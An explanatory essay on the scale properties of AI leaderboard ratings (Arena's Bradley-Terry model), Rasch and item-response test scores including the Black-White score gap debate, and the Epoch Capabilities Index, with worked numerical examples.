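The 400-point scale comes from the system that Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. An Elo rating changes after each game, so recent games count for more. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that Arena's current code instead assumes that models don't change, and fits all the votes together using the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets it out, this model gives each competitor a positive strength α, with

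P(A beats B) = α_A / (α_A + α_B).

Setting α = 10^(S/400) turns this into the first formula. Psychometricians use the same formula for tests, with a question in place of one competitor. Arena chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, and counts a tie as half a win for each model.

The formula also makes predictions that votes can test. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the odds multiply to 1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16, so A should beat C about 76 per cent of the time. Suppose A actually wins 70 per cent of its votes against C. That win rate implies a lead of 147 points, but the results for the other two pairs imply a lead of 200, so no three ratings can fit all the results.

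### The scale type of a rating

According to Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, ratings can reproduce the odds for every pair of models exactly when the logarithms of those odds add up to zero around every loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. For example, if A beats B 64 per cent of the time, B beats C 64 per cent of the time and A beats C 76 per cent of the time, the sum in base-10 logarithms is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0.

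If ratings that reproduce the odds exist, they are unique up to an added constant. Suppose S and S′ are two such sets of ratings. Each probability corresponds to only one rating gap in the formula, so S_A − S_B = S′_A − S′_B, and therefore S′_A − S_A = S′_B − S_B. The two sets differ by the same amount for every model, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the models. Arena has to choose the constant by convention. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), it did so by fixing Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114. The number 400 sets the unit, and replacing it with 200 would halve every gap. If the constant and the unit are both left open, the ratings form an interval scale.

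Bradley-Terry strengths form a ratio scale. Adding c points to every rating multiplies every strength by 10^(c/400), which leaves the ratios between strengths unchanged. A model with twice the strength of another has twice the odds of beating any third model.

These results hold only while the formula stays fixed. Let g be any strictly increasing function with an inverse g⁻¹, and suppose Arena published T = g(S) instead of S. The formula

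P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((g⁻¹(T_B) − g⁻¹(T_A))/400))

would then predict exactly the same votes. The strengths are one such rewriting of the ratings.

| | C | B | A | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 100 | 100 |
| Strength (C = 1) | 1 | 1.78 | 3.16 | 0.78 | 1.38 |

B's lead over C equals A's lead over B in ratings but is smaller in strengths. No vote could be evidence for one description over the other. The two leads are equal in ratings because the formula makes the probability of winning depend on the difference between two ratings, whereas with strengths it depends on their ratio. Thomson's two temperature scales differ in the same way, since one is the logarithm of the other.

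Votes can still violate the requirement that the probability of winning depend on the difference in ratings. One can test this requirement without choosing a curve by treating a higher win rate as a larger gap and checking, as with pitch, that two larger gaps combine to make a larger total gap.

Votes that meet this condition may still not determine which curve to use. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes a general model in which any suitable curve converts differences into probabilities. Its special cases include Bradley-Terry and the model that psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, which uses the normal curve. The next table shows the predictions of the two curves for a chain of AI models in which each beats the next 64 per cent of the time.

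| Steps between two models | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The curves differ clearly only for models that are far apart, and Moondra and colleagues note that Arena more often pairs models of similar rank. But the choice of curve affects the size of large gaps. A win rate of 99 per cent corresponds to eight steps on the logistic curve and six and a half on the normal one.

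### Whether one number per model fits the votes

Xing tested the loop condition on Arena votes. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds came from loops that no ratings could reproduce, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). The ratings still predicted votes almost as well as the observed win rates did, and no single loop stood out. Counting ties as half wins weakened the result (p = 0.06).

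When the rating gaps around a loop of models do not add up to zero, the gaps are inconsistent, but the models can still have a consistent order. With win rates of 64, 64 and 70 per cent, for example, A is clearly ahead of B, and B of C. However, Xing shows that fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to such results can produce the wrong order. Suppose each pair of models gets 100 votes, and A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 80 to 20. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ratings rank models by total wins, so B comes first with 128 to A's 107, even though A beat both of the others. The order also depends on the pool of opponents, because removing C would put A ahead of B.

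In an intransitive result, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the three cannot even be put in order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looked for such results when a language model judges answers to the same instruction. It tested four sets of three models, some closely matched and some far apart, and found intransitive judgements in all four. Intransitive results on single prompts may disappear when researchers combine many contests. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and Elo ratings put them in the same order as several voting methods did. That agreement supports the order of the models but not the sizes of the gaps between their ratings.

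The clearest evidence about rating gaps comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.8 million Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. It compared how often one model beat another with the win rate implied by their results against shared opponents. Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the results against shared opponents implied 60.3 per cent. The gap between the two models is therefore 105 points when calculated from the direct votes and 73 when calculated from the results against shared opponents.

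Ratings generally understated the gap between related models in this way. Compared with unrelated pairs, the log odds were 1.37 times what the rating gap predicted for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for two sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 times for other models from one company. This may be because near-copies share most of their features, so voters judge them on the few details that differ, whereas a choice between unrelated models depends more on taste. The figures fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 if ties count as half wins, as they do on Arena. A smaller set of votes from April to July 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with wide margins of error.

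Correcting for these effects barely changes the leaderboard. On the older votes, no model moved more than 8 points, because about 89 per cent of votes were between unrelated models. But companies usually present progress as the gap between a new version and the one before it, and the ratings are least accurate for those gaps. Bakshi and colleagues recommend using direct votes between the two versions instead, and their simulations suggest that about 260 of these votes would estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

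The ratio scale of strengths is sometimes also taken to support Luce's choice axiom (1959), that the odds between two answers stay the same when a third is available. Arena shows only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues tested the axiom by giving language-model judges three. Suppose models A and B come from different companies. Adding an answer from a near-copy of A raised the odds of B's answer over A's by about 10 per cent more than adding an unrelated answer of similar strength did, because the near-copy took votes mostly from A. Within single prompts, the average effect was about 3 per cent and could have been zero.

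### Prompts, style and voters

Combining different kinds of prompts can make the formula fail even if it holds exactly for each kind. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for stories. On code, A leads B by 400 points and B ties with C. On stories, A ties with B and B leads C by 400 points.

| Win rate | Code | Stories | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| B against C | 50% | 91% | 70% |
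| A against C | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Based on the first two results for all prompts, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 85 per cent of comparisons, but A wins 91 per cent. A different mix of prompts would also change the gaps. With only code prompts, all of A's lead over C would come from the gap between A and B.

The mix of prompts on Arena changes. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from single-model chats, which it had converted into comparisons. The new prompts tended to be longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. Arena expected scores to shift only slightly. It also added terms to the formula to correct for two biases in the new votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat.

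Ratings may also depend on voters' languages. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate ratings for different languages and tasks, using about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic language family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rating gaps were also much larger within languages than overall, and the researchers concluded that the overall ranking hides groups of voters who agree among themselves. But some groups had as few as 50 votes, which can produce extreme ratings by chance. The researchers also measured how well each group's ratings fitted the same votes they had used to calculate them. The differences between languages could therefore be smaller than they appear.

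In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) propose choosing a leaderboard's top few models so that no large group of users would prefer some other model to all of them. They found that Bradley-Terry rankings of Arena data can fail to meet this condition.

Voters also tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Arena's "style control" adds a term to the formula for the difference in these features between the two answers, and estimates how much they affect votes. It has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method. With style control, a 100-point lead means that a model would win 64 per cent of the votes if the two answers had the same style. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently when models could search the web, and temporarily left the correction out of its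 search leaderboard, so a 100-point lead there included any advantage from style.

A good fit can't show whether voters are rewarding style. If a model's formatting adds the same amount to its rating against every opponent, the log odds of winning still add up to zero around every loop of models. Xing points out that the ratings then reproduce the votes perfectly but measure quality and formatting together.

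Arena, formerly LMArena, publishes confidence intervals for its ratings and uses them to give each model a best and worst plausible rank. These ranges account for chance in the votes, but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong or that other prompts and voters would give different ratings.

### Odds of winning and amounts of ability

The odds of winning are sometimes what people want to know. Being good at chess mostly means winning games, so a scale of winning odds measures nearly the right attribute. Similarly, a company that wants a chatbot its customers will prefer can use Arena's odds directly if its customers resemble Arena's voters and ask for similar things. For that purpose, the ratings have an advantage over benchmark accuracy, because the formula gives gaps between ratings a definite meaning and yields predictions that can be tested.

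Winning odds may not measure amounts of ability. A chess engine that beats a grandmaster in 999 of 1,000 games has 999 times the grandmaster's Bradley-Terry strength, a lead of about 1,200 rating points, but few people would say it plays 999 times as well. Some of its advantage comes from finding better moves, but much comes from never making the single clear mistake that can lose a game between strong players.

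The best engines rarely make such mistakes, so they draw most games against one another from the normal starting position. If draws count as half wins, their ratings are close together, even if one engine is much better at analysing difficult positions. Tournament organisers therefore use openings that favour one side, which leads to more decisive games and can reveal larger rating gaps between the same engines.

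Even the length of a match affects the gaps between ratings. A chess player who wins 60 per cent of single games against an opponent leads by 70 points. If we instead count best-of-three matches, and the games are independent, the same player wins 64.8 per cent and leads by 106 points. For a player who wins 90 per cent of single games, the lead grows from 382 points to 616. The smaller lead grows by about 50 per cent and the larger by about 61 per cent, so counting matches changes the ratio between the gaps as well as the unit, even though the players' skill is unchanged.

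Someone who defends winning odds as a measure of ability can include the rules of the contest in the definition of the attribute. Ability at standard games and ability at games from unbalanced openings would then be two attributes, each with its own ratings. Arena's ratings would measure how likely its voters are to prefer a model on the prompts they enter. This makes the gaps between ratings meaningful, but it gives up the claim that they are amounts of general ability. For example, if two models answer most everyday questions well, one could become far better at research mathematics without winning many more votes.

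The odds also depend on how well voters can tell answers apart. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. According to the curves fitted to each person's choices, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61 per cent of the time at the smallest gap, and the most sensitive 94 per cent. In rating points, that gap was six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive.

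Nobody knows the true gap in quality between two AI answers, so an even vote could mean that they are equally good or that voters can't see which is better. Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In the experiment with bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of a gap that a single choice did not. This has not been tested for votes on AI answers, and a long answer might take more time to judge simply because it takes longer to read.

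## School test scores and the Rasch model

The formula behind Arena's ratings also serves as a model of school tests. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published this model in 1960. Some psychometricians argue that it measures pupils' abilities on an interval scale, while others reply that the equal intervals are an assumption of the model rather than a result. The dispute matters for AI because the Epoch Capabilities Index uses a model of the same family.

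### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. A curve, which statisticians call the link function, turns the difference between them into a chance of success. In the Rasch model the curve is the logistic function, so that

log odds of a correct answer = θ − b.

The logarithms are natural, so a pupil whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance, of getting it right.

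Suppose Ana has an ability of 3 and Ben an ability of 1. The table gives their log odds on two questions, with the chance of success in brackets.

| | Question 1 (b = 0) | Question 2 (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (θ = 3) | 3 (95%) | 2 (88%) |
| Ben (θ = 1) | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) |
| Gap in log odds | 2 | 2 |
| Gap in percentage points | 22 | 38 |

Ana's lead in percentage points depends on the question's difficulty, b, but her lead in log odds is always (3 − b) − (1 − b) = 2 because b cancels.

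The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each question, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

log odds = a(θ − b).

Suppose question 2 has a discrimination of 2, while question 1 stays at 1. Ana's log odds on question 2 rise to 4 (98 per cent) and Ben's stay at 0, so her lead is now 4 on question 2 and 2 on question 1. Question 2 is also now easier than question 1 for Ana but harder for Ben. This difference in order violates single cancellation, so no additive representation can fit.

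Unequal discriminations are less of a problem for the ratios of gaps. A third pupil, Cal, with an ability of 2, has log odds of 2 on both questions, halfway between Ben and Ana each time. So as long as every curve is logistic, only the zero and the unit of ability are still arbitrary in the two-parameter model. Most of the dispute is about whether anything requires the curves to be logistic.

Many tests also need a third parameter for guessing, because the Rasch curve falls toward zero for the weakest pupils, who can still guess some answers correctly.

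### The case for equal intervals

Benjamin Wright, a psychometrician at the University of Chicago, compares raw test scores to counts of apples of different sizes, which give only an order (*S. S. Stevens Revisited*, 1997). He thought that the Rasch model could build an interval scale from such counts.

One argument for this is that the model compares two pupils in the same way whichever questions they answer. Take only the questions that exactly one of Ana and Ben gets right. If their answers are independent, the odds that Ana is the one who got it right are

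e^(3 − b) / e^(1 − b) = e² ≈ 7.4.

She should therefore win about 88 per cent of these questions whether the test is easy or hard. Rasch called this property "specific objectivity". A researcher can check for it by splitting a test into an easy half and a hard half and comparing the results.

Wright also tried to meet Norman Campbell's demand for an operation like addition. *Rasch Model derived from Campbell Concatenation* (Wright, 1988) shows how adding a question can make one pupil perform like another. Suppose Ana answers question 1 together with a question of difficulty 5, and we count only the times when she gets both right or both wrong. Her odds on the two questions multiply, so her log odds add up to 3 + (3 − 5) = 1, the same as Ben's on question 1 alone. The same extra question also brings her down to Ben's level on question 2. Odds multiply for any two independent answers, so the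 addition is not itself evidence for the model. The empirical claim is that the same extra question brings Ana to Ben's level on every other question, and this fails if the questions' discriminations differ.

The third argument uses conjoint measurement. In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on θ − b, so pupils and questions have an additive representation. The chances therefore satisfy double cancellation and every other condition that additivity implies. But nobody can observe these chances, because a pupil normally answers a question once. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, instead grouped people by total score and used the share of each group that got each question right.

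They analysed two sets of data. One covered 490 released prisoners and nine yes-or-no facts that the United States Board of Parole used in its decisions, such as whether the prisoner had finished school. The other came from 1,094 Danish military recruits who took an intelligence test that Rasch had found to fit his model. For each set, they compared the Rasch estimates with those from a program that searches for the increasing rescaling of the shares that makes the table most nearly additive.

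| | Prisoners | Recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of ability estimates | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Remaining departure from additivity ("stress") | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Violations of double cancellation | 690 of 2,916 (24%) | 625 of 5,586 (11%) |

The violations are of the form of double cancellation that a consistent order of rows and columns does not guarantee. The recruits' data came closer to additivity, as expected, but 11 per cent is still high compared with the 0.2 to 2.6 per cent found in a study of loudness that Perline and colleagues cite. The smallest group of recruits had 10 members, so chance must explain some of the violations, but Perline and colleagues had no way to work out how many.

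The near-perfect correlations are weak evidence for equal intervals, because the correlation was just as high for the prisoners, where additivity failed badly. The usual measure of fit was also misleading, because it indicated that the Rasch model fitted the prisoners' data well overall, even though the difficulties of six of the nine items changed significantly between high and low scorers. The whole analysis also treats people with the same total as equally able, which is justified only if the Rasch model is true.

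George Karabatsos in 2001 and Clintin Davis-Stober in 2009 published statistical methods that impose the cancellation conditions on the success rates and test whether the data depart from them by more than sampling error would explain. These methods make the conditions testable on ordinary test data, but they do not settle whether the Rasch model is a version of conjoint measurement, which Karabatsos disputed. Conjoint measurement starts from an observed order, while the Rasch model starts from probabilities that nobody can observe directly.

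### Redrawing the curves

As with Arena's ratings, any strictly increasing function of ability fits the answers equally well if the curves change to match. Suppose we leave abilities up to 2 alone and triple all distances above 2. Ana moves from 3 to 5, so her lead over Cal is now three times Cal's lead over Ben, instead of equal to it. If we redraw every curve so that a pupil at 5 has the chances a pupil at 3 had before, all three pupils keep the same chance on every question. Bond and Lang (2012) write in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* that most psychometricians accept this argument, which goes back to Frederic Lord.

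Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, found that harder questions tended to have higher discriminations in all six of his data sets. Stretching the upper part of the ability scale makes the curves there less steep, and he gave an example of a transformation that removed the correlation. Both scales are convenient, one because difficulty is uncorrelated with discrimination and the other because every curve is logistic, but they had different intervals.

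A supporter of the Rasch model can reply to this objection that the model makes a testable prediction. For a single question, the logistic curve is only a definition, because we can always choose an ability scale that makes one rising curve logistic. But once we have chosen that scale, we can't stretch it again to fit the other questions. Their curves may or may not be logistic with the same slope, which is an empirical matter, and for most imaginable tests they would not be. If they are, and there are enough questions spread finely over the whole range, the only rescalings that keep all the curves parallel are those that change just the zero point and the unit.

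The stretching argument also applies to weight. Replacing each weight m with e^m still fits the results from a pan balance, yet nobody concludes that weight is only ordinal. Physicists keep the additive numbers because they are simpler to use. In *Measurement Theory*, Linacre (1994) similarly argues that researchers turn orderings from tests into linear measures because linear measures are more useful, and that Rasch gave them a way to do it.

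I think the comparison with weight shows that Lord's argument alone cannot make ability ordinal.

A balance, however, gives consistent sums for any objects that fit in its pans, while the curves of test questions are only approximately parallel, and often only after the test's designers have dropped questions that did not fit the model. The equal intervals then apply to ability on the kind of question that remained.

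### Michell's critique

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, objects to an earlier step, arguing that the levels of an attribute can be ordered without the gaps between them having any definite size. Suppose children learn to count, then to add, then to multiply, and each stage requires the one before. The stages are ordered, but there may be no fact about whether the gap between counting and adding is larger than the gap between adding and multiplying.

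Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, calls a science pathological when its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it, and then ignore the fact that they haven't. He thinks psychometricians have done both with the hypothesis that some psychological attributes are quantitative. He blames a faulty definition of measurement for hiding the problem. Stevens defined measurement as any assignment of numerals by rule, which lets psychometricians measure intelligence without asking whether it is a quantity. In *Thorndike's Credo*, Michell traces the assumption that psychological attributes are quantitative to Edward Thorndike's 1918 slogan that whatever exists, exists in some amount. He calls the belief that all ordered attributes are quantitative "the psychometrician's fallacy".

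Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept that Michell's criticism is relevant to classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus error. They consider it largely irrelevant to item response theory. Michell wanted psychometricians to test for quantity with conjoint measurement, whose conditions allow no error. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that item response models use probabilities because real answers contain error, not because anyone stopped thinking critically. They also argue that nobody can test the hypothesis of quantity in isolation, since any test relies on further assumptions.

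In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) answers that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, Michell (2008) still found that users of item response models had not seriously tested the hypothesis. Hood (2013) disagrees, arguing that psychometricians do not seem indifferent to evidence, since they choose between rival models of the same data and revise their ideas of what counts as evidence.

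Both sides are partly right. The Rasch model can fail, as it did for the prisoners, so testing its fit checks something we would expect to see if the intervals were equal. But researchers usually compare it with the two-parameter model, which also places ability on a line of real numbers. Choosing the better of the two does not show that either is better than a model in which ability has only an order.

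### When every question separates pupils perfectly

Louis Guttman described the extreme case of such an order in 1944. On a Guttman scale, anyone who gets a question right also gets every easier question right. With three questions, the only possible results are none right, the easiest right, the two easiest right, and all three right. A pupil's total therefore shows which questions the pupil got right.

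Questions with very high discriminations produce a Guttman scale. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 2, halfway between Ben and Ana. With a discrimination of 1, Ana has a 73 per cent chance of getting it right and Ben 27 per cent. With a discrimination of 5, the chances are 99.3 and 0.7 per cent, and they approach 100 and 0 as discrimination rises further. In that limit, Ana's ability could be 3 or 30 without changing any answer, so the answers give the order of the pupils but no information about the gaps between their abilities.

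This result is awkward for the view that the Rasch model measures amounts of ability. A more precise ruler gives better information about lengths, but perfectly precise questions would remove all information about intervals. The intervals therefore seem to come from the pupils' mistakes.

The best reply is that how often a pupil makes mistakes is evidence of the distance between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. A pupil just above a question's level sometimes gets it wrong, and a pupil far above it hardly ever does. If we could only put one object in each pan of a balance, we would learn which was heavier but not by how much. This limitation of the experiment would not show that weight lacks intervals.

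But this reply makes the size of a gap depend on how error-prone pupils are, and they may not be equally error-prone at every level. If a noisy exam room halved everyone's log odds on every question, only the unit would change. If it did this only on hard questions, which mostly distinguish strong pupils from one another, the gaps between strong pupils would look smaller than the gaps between weak ones. A researcher might notice that the hard questions had lower discriminations, but a transformation like Lord's could remove that pattern by rescaling ability, so the researcher could not tell from the answers alone whether the errors or the ability scale was uneven.

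### Models that keep only order

Some psychometricians avoid the problem by not assuming a particular curve. Robert Mokken, a Dutch political scientist, proposed the best-known model of this kind in 1971. It assumes that the questions all measure a single ability, that a pupil's answers are independent of one another once we know that ability, and that the chance of a correct answer never falls as ability rises. All three assumptions remain true if we stretch the ability scale unevenly, so the model treats ability as ordinal.

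These assumptions are enough to justify ranking pupils by the number of right answers. For any level of ability, the share of pupils above it is at least as large among those with a higher total as among those with a lower one (first-order stochastic dominance). A stricter version of the model also requires that the curves never cross, so that the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. When their discriminations are unequal, Ana and Ben's two questions meet the basic assumptions, but their curves cross.

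Mokken's method measures how close a test comes to a Guttman scale. Suppose 80 of 100 pupils answer an easy question correctly and 40 answer a hard one correctly. If the answers were unrelated, we would expect 8 pupils to get the hard question right and the easy one wrong. If only 2 do, the coefficient for this pair is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect Guttman scale and 0 for unrelated questions, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.3.

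For many purposes, a school needs only the order of its pupils' scores. Sijtsma and colleagues argue in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024) that decisions based on tests are often binary or use only a few broad levels. A college that admits the 200 highest scorers would admit the same people under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. The type of scale matters when someone asks how much pupils have gained or whether a gap between two groups has grown.

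### The Black-White test score gap

American researchers have long asked when the gap in average test scores between Black and white children appears. In *The Black-White Test Score Gap Through Third Grade*, Fryer and Levitt found that Black children lost about 0.10 standard deviations a year relative to other children over the first four years of school, which suggested that something during those years was widening the gap.

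Bond and Lang use an example to show why such a conclusion depends on the scale. A test covers three skills that children always learn in the same order, and a child's score is the number of skills mastered. Two Black children score 0 and 2, and two white children score 1 and 2. A year later each child has learned one more skill, so the Black children score 1 and 3 and the white children score 2 and 3. The difference in means is half a skill both times. But if the second skill is trivial, scores of 1 and 2 are nearly equivalent, and the gap has disappeared by the second year. If instead the first and third skills are trivial, there was no gap at first and a large one a year later.

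They then looked at reading scores from two national surveys. One followed 11,414 children who started kindergarten, at about age five, in 1998. The other gave about 2,800 scores for each grade from kindergarten to third grade, when children are about nine. In each grade, they measured the gap as the difference between the white and Black means divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. They searched a flexible family of increasing functions for the rescalings that made this gap grow least and most between kindergarten and third grade. They also looked for the rescaling that made early scores correlate best with later ones.

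| Scale | First survey: kindergarten → third grade | Change | Second survey: kindergarten → third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 → 0.75 | +0.35 | 0.25 → 0.61 | +0.36 |
| Least growth | 0.46 → 0.51 | +0.05 | 0.24 → 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Most growth | 0.11 → 0.75 | +0.64 | 0.05 → 0.63 | +0.58 |
| Best correlation | 0.47 → 0.73 | +0.26 | 0.24 → 0.19 | −0.05 |

Every scale in the table ranks the children in the same order, but in the second survey the gap more than doubles on the original scale and almost disappears on another. The results differ so much between scales partly because the two grades' scores barely overlap. In the first survey, about 95 per cent of children starting kindergarten scored below the lowest third-grade score. A rescaling can therefore compress the kindergarten scores while hardly changing the third-grade scores. Putting tests for different school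 years on one scale, which test designers call vertical scaling, requires comparing gaps at the bottom of the range with gaps at the top.

The extreme scales look artificial because they are nearly flat over long ranges of scores and then jump. Bond and Lang reply that this might suit a test on which most beginners know almost nothing and a few can already read. Their case does not depend on these scales, because the scale with the best correlation, a less arbitrary choice, reduces the growth in the first survey and reverses it in the second. The second result is less secure because the scale was fitted on kindergartners, and about 18 per cent of the third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner.

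Item response theory did not prevent this, although the first survey used it. The survey's published scores estimate how many questions each child would have answered correctly on the full test. That number rises with ability (θ), but not in a straight line, so if θ has equal intervals, the published scores do not. When Bond and Lang consulted experts in educational measurement, none claimed that test scores are on interval scales. One reported that colleagues' reactions were split between "that is deeply disturbing" and "that cannot be important".

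Some of the findings depend less on the choice of scale. In another analysis of the first survey, Bond and Lang gave the children in every grade the same set of scores, assigned by rank, so that only changes in rank could affect the gap. With the kindergarten scores, the gap rose only from 0.40 to 0.44 by the end of first grade, and then to 0.62 by the end of third grade. With the third-grade scores, it rose from 0.49 to 0.51 and then to 0.75. The early growth therefore seems to come mostly from the scale, while much of the later growth reflects changes in rank. On all four scales, the gap at the start of kindergarten disappeared once Bond and Lang adjusted for family background.

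One way to choose between scales is to tie scores to an outcome outside the test. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average years of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap between Black and white children was large and roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade. Intervals on this scale have a meaning in years of education, but the numbers measure a child's prospects instead of reading ability. The spacing of scores also depends on the outcome chosen, and would differ between wages and the logarithm of wages.

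### Judging teachers by their pupils' gains

School systems in the United States have used "value-added" measures, which rate teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise, in decisions about pay and dismissal. Bond and Lang cite a 2010 example by Lang in which the ranking of teachers depends heavily on the scale. Suppose one teacher's pupils go from 20 to 30 and another's from 60 to 68. The first teacher has the larger gain, 10 points to 8. Squaring the scores keeps the pupils in the same order, but the gains become 500 and 1,024, so the second teacher ranks higher.

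The comparison is safer when pupils start from the same point. If both classes had started at 60 and finished at 65 and 68, every increasing rescaling would give the second teacher the larger gain. In real classes, where scores vary, the same holds if both classes start with identical distributions of scores and one class's final distribution dominates the other's. If a school assigns its strongest pupils to one teacher and its weakest to another, its teacher ratings depend on how the test's designers spaced the scores.

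## The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers face a problem similar to that of schools putting tests for different ages on one scale. A benchmark that separates today's strongest models is usually so hard that older models all score near zero, and the benchmarks that separated the older models are now too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* said that the index would let Epoch AI track trends over longer periods. Epoch AI has since used the index to argue that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, a claim that depends on the sizes of the gaps between models' scores.

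### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each AI model a capability C, give each benchmark a difficulty D and a discrimination α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The index uses the two-parameter model of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question and an average score in place of the probability of a correct answer. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Discrimination is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small rise in capability then takes an AI model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

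The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have given 6,802 scores, so about four fifths are missing. The fit can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as scores from other models connect their benchmarks. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

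Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the published scale. WeirdML has unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI has abstract visual puzzles.

| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A rise of ten index points corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML, from 39 to 59 per cent, and 47 on ARC-AGI, from 25 to 72 per cent. Dividing the difference in log odds between two scores by the benchmark's α converts it back to index points. This gives 0.81 / 0.08 for WeirdML and 2.04 / 0.21 for ARC-AGI, both about 10.

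### Zero, unit and "impressive" jumps

The scores leave the zero and the unit of C open. Take any positive k and any c, and let C′ = kC + c, D′ = kD + c and α′ = α/k. Then

α′(C′ − D′) = (α/k) × k(C − D) = α(C − D),

so every predicted score stays the same. As with pupils' abilities in the two-parameter model, no other change has this property while the formula stands, so C has an interval scale if the formula is right.

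Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the published index, Epoch converts the fitted values linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. As with a thermometer's two fixed points, choosing these two values doesn't determine the spacing between them.

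Epoch AI describes the scale as "linear" and writes that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also says that the slope of a trend in the index means nothing by itself, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. An interval scale allows these comparisons. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not be linear in the index.

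The word "impressive" adds a judgement that is not part of the fit. Equal steps on the index represent equal changes in the log odds of scoring well, adjusted for each benchmark's discrimination. People may not find equal steps equally impressive, and the little evidence that Ho and colleagues offer suggests that they do not. When Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, yet many people were less impressed by the second. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the change less striking, and they warn that the estimates for early models rest on sparse data.

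### Halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Because C has no natural unit, Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". On their scale, o1-mini at its highest reasoning setting is about half a jump above GPT-4.

They also relate C to the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes these horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted the map

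time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

with the horizon in minutes. It accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

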